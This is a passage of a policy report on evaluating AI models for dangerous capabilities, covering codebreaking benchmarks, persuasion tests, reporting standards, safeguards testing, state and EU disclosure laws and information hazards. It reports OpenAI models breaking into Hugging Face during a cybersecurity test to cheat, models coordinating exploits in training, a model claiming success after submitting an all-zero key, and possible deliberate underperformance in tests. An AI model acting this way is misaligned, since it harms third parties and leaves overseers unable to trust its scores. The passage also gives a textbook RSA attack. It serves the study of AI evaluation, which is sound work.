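| Part | Number of tasks | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 135 | 97.8% | 94.1% (best expert) |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 150 | 56.0% | 81.2% (average, on 100 of the tasks) |
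| Proofs | 30 | 85.4% | 94.0% (average) |

The capture-the-flag challenges come from hacking competitions. Each one contains a deliberate weakness, which the model has to exploit to recover a hidden message. In one of them, a program encrypts the same message m twice with the same RSA number n, using the exponents 71 and 101. The attacker sees

c₁ = m⁷¹ mod n and c₂ = m¹⁰¹ mod n.

Because 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, the attacker can combine the two:

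c₁³⁷ × c₂⁻²⁶ mod n = m.

(The negative power means dividing by c₂ modulo n.) This recovers the message without factoring n. The trick is in textbooks, and models did well on weaknesses of this kind. They did much worse on lattice problems, which required more original mathematics. A tester who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that models were already better than experts.

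*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses 191 schemes that cryptographers designed to be secure, mostly losing entries in NIST's competitions. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, nearly all with no published practical attack. Models try to break these at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains widely used ciphers with some rounds removed, including seven-round AES.

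The model can read the scheme's code, but a separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow. The model must submit an attack script that works without help, and the evaluators run it against new keys. In some games, the attacker only has to tell two cases apart, so guessing would be right half the time. In those games, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

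| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version (of 142) | Tier 2 success rate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The last column combines different kinds of attack. Together, the models broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but only two of those attacks exploited a flaw in the design. Two others exploited gaps in a specification, and the remaining ten exploited errors in the code the designers submitted. An evaluator measuring codebreaking should count only the two attacks on designs, while one measuring the ability to find software flaws should count nearly all of the others.

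The two design flaws were apparently new. One scheme, SpoC, skips an initial scrambling step when both the message and the data sent with it are empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that an attacker could use this to recover the whole 128-bit key with two requests. The designers of the other scheme, KINDI, left out a standard protection because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 built an attack that exposed an error in the proof.

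Tier 1 scores are harder to interpret because a model may remember a published attack. Fluri and colleagues therefore included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack was published in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. The attacker sees several values computed from the same secret, and the problem is harder with fewer values. The published method works with 11. Two models succeeded with 25 using simpler algebra, but none succeeded with 15 or reconstructed the published method. This suggests that the models can devise an attack themselves, though not yet at the level of the best recent research.

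Three of the eight people who wrote the paper work at Anthropic, whose model came first. The automatic checks leave little room for favouritism in the scoring, but choosing the tasks and time limits still takes judgment. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the findings early results worth watching.

### What a cheap test would have reported about AES

When Anthropic first asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks on AES, the model would not engage with the problem and reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions so that they would look for new ideas, and made some progress on six-round AES, after which the researcher asked why it wasn't trying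 seven rounds.

Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained a technical hint. The researcher first told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, then refused to let it switch to a different cipher, and finally encouraged it to keep aiming for hard research. The model found its main idea within days and had produced about a billion tokens by the time it finished the attack.

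An evaluator running a short test would have stopped at the model's first reply and reported that it could not improve on the best attacks on AES. A large token budget alone might not have helped, because the model had given up before using it. The budget mattered later, since the AES attack took 100 times as many tokens as the largest budget in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, which was 10 million.

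Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of time across their whole benchmark by letting Mythos 5 work for sixteen hours per task instead of two. It broke 47 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and 75 Tier 2 schemes, up from 61. It broke SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours, after 8.9 hours. Counting each version separately, the model solved 57 Tier 2 tasks that it had failed before. In about 49 of these, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and only needed more time to write or run an attack. A tester could therefore have predicted much of the improvement by reading the records of the two-hour runs, but not by counting successes alone.

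How testers organise the work can matter as much as the budget. In the HAWK project, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before a second agent found a way to make it work. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) makes the related argument that a model without specially built tools and procedures stalls on serious codebreaking problems. OpenAI allows for this uncertainty in principle. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with AI laws, evaluators treat the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

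Mythos found the AES attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month, and several hundred hours of work, to learn the necessary cryptography, check the result and write it up, though specialists would probably have been faster.

The attack needs far too many chosen plaintexts for anyone to check it by running it, so the automatic check in CryptanalysisBench would count it as a failure. But evaluators can't accept a claim of success in a model's output without checking it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke none of the Tier 1 schemes, sometimes marked a task complete after submitting an all-zero key. Evaluators who need quick scores will tend to measure only attacks they can run, although a theoretical attack may be the first sign that a cipher in use is getting weaker.

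### Tests that produce a working attack

A model answers a multiple-choice question about viruses with a letter. The score is some evidence of the model's knowledge, but the answer sheet is almost useless to an attacker. To pass a codebreaking test, a model produces a program that recovers keys. Success in a flaw-finding test can also produce a program that breaks into computers, and anyone with a copy can use it, including people who could never have written it. A full laboratory protocol falls between these cases because someone still has to carry it out.

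The danger of a codebreaking test depends on its target. Most of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench lost their competitions, and nobody relies on the weakened versions, so a university can test a model on them with little risk. If a model broke a widely used cipher at full strength, the testers would have a working attack on systems in use. They would have to store it securely and limit who could see it, which is hard to arrange once the attack exists.

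Tests can also do damage while they run. According to CSIS, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test, and the information they obtained there helped them cheat on it. The break-in harmed another company and spoiled the measurement. According to a timeline CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, and OpenAI had patched the immediate flaws and resumed training.

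Isolating the model from the internet reduces this risk but makes the test less realistic, since, as Gekker and colleagues point out, real attackers are usually online. But a model with internet access may look up a known flaw instead of discovering one, so the evaluator can't tell which skill the score reflects. Evaluators may need to test under both conditions, with much stricter controls when the model is online.

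These dangers are a good reason to limit who runs the riskiest tests. For Astra, OpenAI planned to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and to recommend security controls to outside testers. But restrictions have already made independent evidence harder to get. Safeguards blocked Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, two of the models outsiders most needed to know about. The team could test Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with researchers at Anthropic.

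A better arrangement would depend on the target as well as the model. Developers could lift the relevant safeguards for verified academics who want to test models on abandoned or weakened schemes, where a success endangers almost nobody. Only teams that can contain the model and protect what it finds should run tests on full-strength ciphers that are in use.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A skill outside a company's list of hazards may never get a demanding test. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole, and some praised its clearer categories.

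By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A spokesperson said the company had developed new evaluations for it that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

OpenAI has since brought the subject back, but does not measure it before a release. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but sets capability tiers only for the other three. OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are easier to address by monitoring how people use a model after release.

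Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google still calls the level exploratory. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, one with explicit steering and one with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had changed. They report efficacy and propensity separately.

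OpenAI has a point about the limits of such experiments. CSIS notes that propaganda needs an audience and access to a platform, and a laboratory study supplies both. But monitoring begins only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release the model. Google's approach is better suited to a skill whose danger people dispute, because repeated measurements can show whether the skill is growing. Without them, OpenAI may struggle to tell when persuasion has become serious enough to meet its criteria.

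### What a fixed list misses

OpenAI at least considered persuasion before removing it. More troublingly, fixed lists can miss hazards that nobody has considered or that fall between two categories. Codebreaking is nearly an example. Anthropic says that within a year, models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. A mathematical advance that greatly weakened a common cipher might not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity until someone turned it into a working attack, even though it could eventually affect every system that uses the cipher.

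Defenders of lists can reply that broad testing catches what the categories miss. Google compares new versions of a model with earlier ones, partly on general benchmarks, and a large enough improvement can lead to a full assessment. This could give some warning, because codebreaking skill has risen along with general ability. Among Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 broke 9 of the Tier 1 schemes, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42. The relationship is loose, however, since Opus 4.8 broke more schemes than Opus 4.7 but failed on three that the older model had broken.

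A general benchmark also can't show which new danger an improvement has created. If a model's mathematics score jumps, Google's early warning tests still cover only the threats the company has already identified. Google says it continues to look for other areas of risk, and that search matters more than the benchmark. Researchers found the attacks on HAWK and AES by choosing targets outside the usual tests and spending about $100,000 on each. Companies could set aside part of their testing budget for specialists from different fields to do the same, accepting that most of these searches will find nothing.

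## What should a published evaluation contain, and what does the law require?

A developer who reports that a model is below a capability threshold should publish enough for readers to check whether the tests support that conclusion. Suppose a company publishes this summary, in which the model and all the figures are invented:

> The model correctly answered 52 percent of the questions on a virology troubleshooting test, while human experts averaged 60 percent. The model is therefore below our threshold for biological risk.

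The conclusion could be wrong even if both percentages are accurate. Readers don't know how many questions there were, whether refusals counted as wrong answers, who the experts were, or why the company treats any score below theirs as safe. Researchers have listed the facts that would settle these doubts, and a few governments now require companies to publish some of them.

### The 28 items in STREAM

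*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items that developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so few tests will need all 28. Reviewers give each item one point, half a point or none. The information has to be in the model report itself, because readers may miss facts they have to collect from other papers. The score measures only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for candidly describing a poor test.

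A developer starts with the threat model, naming the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability that would help, because the same score can be alarming for one threat and irrelevant to another. The developer also states which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work, so a score below 60 percent, the average for science undergraduates, would show that a model lacked expert-level skill, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it had that skill. The developer also includes a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed, so that readers can judge the test's difficulty.

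The number of questions matters because luck affects scores more on a short test. If the developer used only part of a longer test, readers need to know how it chose the questions. The format matters because a model can pick the right option by chance. A model that reliably answers 40 percent of a set of five-option questions and picks at random on the rest will score 52 percent on average (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), like the model in the invented summary. Developers should also report who wrote the answer key and who checked it, since an error in the key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

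When people grade written answers, STREAM asks for their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they graded (including whether they knew which answers came from a model) and how often they agreed. For an automatic grader, it asks which model was used, what instructions it had and whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts. The comparison matters because automatic graders sometimes give higher marks to models from their own family.

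A simple percentage can exaggerate how well graders agree, so STREAM suggests statistics such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each mark a random 80 percent of answers correct, they will agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

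The items on elicitation help readers judge whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. An early version of a model may be weaker than the one the public gets, so the developer should identify the version it tested and estimate the difference. It should list the active safeguards, describe any attempts to bypass them and say how much refusals affected the score. It should describe the prompts, the tools and the limits on time or tokens, since a higher token limit alone can raise a score.

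When reporting the results, developers should give the average or best score, whichever suits the test, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The best run can matter as much as the average, because an attacker may need only one good answer. For a score p on n independent questions, a rough 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 52 percent on 50 questions, the interval runs from 38 to 66 percent, which includes the experts' 60 percent. With 200 questions, it narrows to 45 to 59 percent. Developers should also report results under other conditions, or state that they didn't try any. In another of STREAM's invented examples, extra software around the model raises its average score from 47.3 to 52.6 percent. Also allowing more time and choosing the best of five answers raises it to 63.7 percent.

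A human comparison makes a score easier to interpret if readers know how many people took part, what qualified them, how they scored, and what time, tools and rewards they had. Rushed experts might do badly, making the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human comparison should explain why and offer another reference point. An earlier model is a poor reference point on its own, because danger can build up in small steps.

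The last five items concern the conclusion. The developer explains how much each piece of evidence contributed, which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered these beforehand. Without such a record, a company can move the threshold after seeing the score. The developer also predicts how much better people will get the model to perform over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if it publishes the weights. It reports whether anyone disagreed and how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, since a reader can reasonably put less trust in a conclusion reached in a day.

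McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item. This is strict, but a total score would be a poor substitute because a company could earn nearly full marks without revealing whether the safeguards were on during testing. Readers need to know that to interpret a low test score.

### Guidance from the network of institutes

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is shorter than STREAM and covers tests of any capability, whether a company, a government or an independent researcher runs them. It recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators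 should share as much as they can by default, with detail in proportion to the system's risks.

Much of the Canadian guidance overlaps with STREAM. Both call for confidence intervals, for example, and the Canadian guidance illustrates why. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that gets 87 right isn't clearly better.

Evaluators should disclose any relationship with the company whose model they test. Readers of CryptanalysisBench, for example, needed to know about its authors' links to Anthropic. This recommendation on conflicts of interest goes further than STREAM, which asks about graders' affiliations and the developer's part in creating a test.

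The Canadian guidance also recommends keeping a large proportion of the questions private, because developers may otherwise train later models on them, even by accident. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would suggest that the model had been trained on the public ones. What else evaluators share should depend on whether the audience is the public, a trusted body such as a government institute, or the developer.

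The guidance covers how evaluators reach a conclusion in less detail than STREAM does. It doesn't include setting thresholds in advance, naming the results that would have changed the evaluators' minds, or reporting disagreements. The guidance is enough for an ordinary benchmark. For a dangerous capability, the main dispute is often whether a score justifies releasing the model, and STREAM's additional items address this.

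### Results with and without safeguards

STREAM requires developers to state whether safeguards were on during testing. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test the model with and without safeguards and publish both results. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, and testing with them shows whether they stop dangerous requests.

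Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four older models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They then turned the questions into realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
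|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both the chemistry scores and the compliance rates to see that o1 depended on its safeguards much more than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and that a thief who stole o1's weights would therefore have gained more than one who stole Gemini's. The chemistry scores alone make o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, while the compliance rates alone make it look as safe as Gemini.

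Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they chose chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They set their cut-offs, 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, only as illustrations. The figures therefore support reporting both results but don't establish how dangerous any of these models was.

A model can score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did so in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that stopped it from refusing also damaged its abilities. A developer that tests only the version without safeguards could therefore underestimate the model. Developers should publish both scores and base their safety decisions on the higher one.

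### Stating the assumptions behind a test

A complete list of results still doesn't show that a model is safe, because the step from failing a test to lacking a dangerous ability depends on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions, defend them and let outside experts review the defence. For an existing model they identify three:

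- The developer has considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task either.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

The assumption about test tasks is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can troubleshoot one method of growing a virus. The model might fail and still help an attacker by suggesting a different method, or a supplier who would do the work. The developer therefore has to show that anyone who can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the test task, which takes detailed knowledge of how attackers work.

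Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards and the ability to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful about harm from a model acting on its own, because the model might deliberately underperform in tests or find methods that no human had considered.

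Predicting the abilities of future models requires more assumptions. Developers often look for a warning skill that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see it. This works only if the warning skill has to come first and the gap between the two is long enough for developers to run a test in it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

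They also propose that regulators halt the development of high-risk systems when developers can't show that the assumptions very probably hold. They say many of the assumptions fail this test now, so the rule would amount to a pause on such systems. Some people may welcome a pause, but justifying one requires a separate argument that it would do more good than harm. Publishing the assumptions is worthwhile with or without the rule, because it lets readers challenge them.

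### The same test, reported better

The company in the opening example might have reported its virology test as follows. The figures are again invented, and those from the original summary are unchanged.

> We tested whether the model can give expert-level advice on laboratory work with viruses. Such advice could help a small group with science degrees but little practical training. The test has 200 questions, each with five options and an unstated number of correct ones. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. Before testing, we told an outside institute that a score below 50 percent, without safeguards, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. With safeguards on, the release version scored 52 percent (95 percent interval 45 to 59). It refused 40 questions, which we counted as wrong. With safeguards off, it scored 66 percent (59 to 73). In both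 cases it had web search and up to 1 million tokens per question. Twelve virologists averaged 60 percent (53 to 67). They had eight hours, internet access and a bonus for high scores. We assume a model that fails these questions could not guide a novice through the work. One of our six reviewers doubted this, because the questions cover only common techniques. The team had nine working days to consider the results. We can't rule out that the model has reached our threshold, so we are applying the stronger protections.

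The conclusion is now the opposite of the original. With safeguards on, the model correctly answered 104 of the 160 questions it attempted, or 65 percent, so its low overall score came almost entirely from refusals. An attacker who got past the refusals would have had a model that scored about as well as the experts.

The report still lacks a sample question, the prompts and a prediction about future performance. But readers learn enough in about 200 words to see why the original conclusion was wrong.

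### How complete are real reports?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Usually, two of them scored each test separately. The whole group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

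Of the 23 items in their tally, the reports fully satisfied eight for at least one test and partly satisfied another eight. No report satisfied the other seven, even partly. Each individual test satisfied fewer items than the reports did combined. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

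Some of the gaps affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

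OpenAI used the easier version of that test too, in which each question has a single correct option. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, so readers would have thought o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later gave both models the version in which they had to find every correct option. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not that it might hide an improvement, though SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

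Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan a sequence of steps, which would be far more useful to an attacker. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described how it elicited its model's capabilities, or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion.

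Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Other companies disclosed much less. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta summarised its tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague statement that it had detected no "meaningful uplift", and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that disclosures ranged from scores with human comparisons to minimal descriptions without numbers.

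People disagree about whether reporting has improved. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline in quality, and adds that developers often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about the evaluators' methods. Scores from three reports in one season can't show which view is right, and they predate the models and state laws of 2026.

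Outside evaluators have since published some good examples. SecureBio reported testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter off. It found that the model exceeded all expert scores on its question-and-answer tests, but described the results on longer practical tasks as less conclusive. Readers therefore know how long the evaluators had, that one safeguard was off, and which results to trust most. A model's trained refusals are separate from its filters, so evaluators should report the status of both.

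A more complete report doesn't necessarily describe a better test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes its own completeness score, warns that developers may present a high score as proof of a rigorous evaluation. Critics call this "safetywashing", or creating an appearance of safety without improving safety. STREAM could be misused in the same way, so reviewers should use it to find missing information and then judge the test itself.

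### Legal duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

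A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses risks and uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish any significant change within 30 days, along with the reasons for the change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but don't have to publish test results.

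The law requires only "summaries" and doesn't specify how many questions, runs or experts a developer must describe. It encourages but doesn't require companies to match the industry's best practice. The three sentences at the start of this section might be enough, or nearly enough, to meet this requirement for the one assessment they describe.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may therefore matter more. If the company in the example knew that its model had scored 66 percent without safeguards, calling the model "below our threshold" could well be misleading. The company could defend itself by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

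The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what companies must report. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Helping a human attacker break a cipher doesn't clearly fit any of these. On this reading, a developer could leave codebreaking tests out of its report, however good the model was at them, unless it had assessed that skill as part of one of the listed risks.

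Like the idea of marginal risk, the definition excludes information a model provides if people can already find it elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature because the original bill was too broad and vague. She signed those amendments in March 2026, bringing the Act into line with California's law.

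The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical. One small difference in wording could matter. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, and California's law doesn't contain those words. New York still requires only summaries of test results.

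Both states let developers remove information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. These conditions are sensible because readers can see that something is missing and investigators may be able to recover it later. But neither state's redaction clause requires an outsider to check whether the reasons are good. And a developer that never puts a detail into its summary arguably hasn't redacted anything, so it may not have to explain the omission.

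In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Even $3 million is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as large. New York is preparing to enforce its law. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that the state opened registration in November, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a dedicated team to enforce the law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which starts in 2027.

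Both laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company whose framework promised to publish every item in STREAM, a voluntary standard, would be legally required to do so. The most open companies could make this promise to prove they are serious, but the legal duty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

### The European Union and the White House Accord

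The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin to enforce them with fines. Companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, the makers of the most capable models write a detailed model report for regulators. They also publish a summary, without the sensitive details, if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

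The table compares the rules on publication as of December 2026.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Voluntary, alongside binding duties in the AI Act |
| What the public gets about tests | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | A summary, if necessary for dealing with serious risks |
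| When | By the model's release | By the model's release | No automatic publication with every release |
| Must the company explain what it removes? | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes, as far as is safe | Not to the public |

The White House Accord of September 2026 adds no legal duty to publish, because the signing companies' commitments are voluntary. California's law is therefore, for now, the main American rule requiring developers to tell the public anything about their tests for catastrophic risk.

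### Does detailed reporting cost too much?

Developers can object that long lists of requirements take time their safety teams need for testing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking mainly for facts a careful evaluator would already have. They found that a few sentences were enough for many items, and they provide a three-page template in which a developer describes its standard methods once. Outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best.

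Some evaluation work is expensive, especially human comparisons. In STREAM's invented example, 15 experts each work up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of at most $24,000 before bonuses. A company with revenues above $500 million can afford that, but a small developer may not be able to. STREAM lets such a developer explain the cost and compare its model with a more capable one instead.

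Time is a bigger problem than money, because companies often finish their reports just before a release. A developer can reduce the pressure by writing down the threat model, thresholds and methods before the test, when it has to decide on them anyway. It then only has to add the results and their interpretation. If adding those would still delay the release, the safety team probably hasn't had enough time to consider the results.

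The objection about trade secrets is stronger, but it applies to only a few items. A competitor learns almost nothing from the number of questions, the refusal rate or the date a company set its threshold, but could learn a lot from prompts and software that took months to develop. STREAM lets a company keep such details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body publicly confirms what it found.

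This arrangement depends on the outside reviewer, so a statement that "independent experts reviewed our methods" is of little use if readers don't know who the experts were, what they saw or who paid them. The confirmation should name the organisation, describe the material it examined and say whether it agreed with the company's conclusion.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that companies also have an incentive to disclose selectively. McCaslin and colleagues compare AI with medicine, where Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years while patients took it. Medical researchers now have a standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, even though drug companies also have valuable secrets. AI companies can reasonably keep their prompting methods private, but a score that contradicts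 their safety claim should not be protected as a trade secret.

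## What should be withheld, and does withholding work?

Developers may also have safety reasons for leaving details out of a report, since tests of dangerous skills can produce information that would help an attacker. The laws of California and New York let companies remove details to protect the public, but don't specify which ones. Withholding too much leaves readers unable to check a company's safety claims, and may leave defenders unaware of a weakness they could have repaired.

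### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom lists many types, and three of them matter most for evaluation reports:

- Data hazard: specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
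- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk, even without the details. When one country builds a nuclear bomb, others learn that the project can succeed.
- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but someone increases the risk by drawing attention to it.

Attention hazards are awkward for evaluators because choosing what to test means judging what is most dangerous. An attacker has to search countless ways to do harm for a good one, and publishing that judgment can narrow the search. As Bostrom points out, the better defenders concentrate on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. A report can avoid most of this risk by describing its threat model broadly. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with at most a science degree and about $15,000 tries to make one of the most strictly regulated biological agents. Readers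 can see from this what the developer is worried about, and such a group would learn almost nothing new from it.

Concealment has its own risks. An enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into finding it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious the hazards on his list are, or compare them with the benefits of spreading information, so the list is useful for noticing a risk but isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

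### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to make that comparison. An attacker gains from a publication only if they can use the knowledge in it and would not have had it anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it.

The table illustrates this with invented figures for each attacker's chance of being able to carry out a new attack on a cipher.

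| Attacker | If nobody publishes | If the discoverer publishes a paper | If the discoverer also publishes working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Skilled criminal group | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Amateur | 0% | 2% | 70% |

The paper raises the criminals' chance by 50 percentage points, but the agency's by only 5 and the amateur's by only 2. The code helps the amateur most. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction for AI research, where a new insight helps people who were close to discovering it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model's weights help those who couldn't afford to train one.

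Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new, if it leads more people to look for a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend that researchers ignore the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every researcher could publish a hazardous result on the grounds that the others were about to. The chance that attackers will discover the result themselves is still relevant to the decision.

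### Five levels of disclosure

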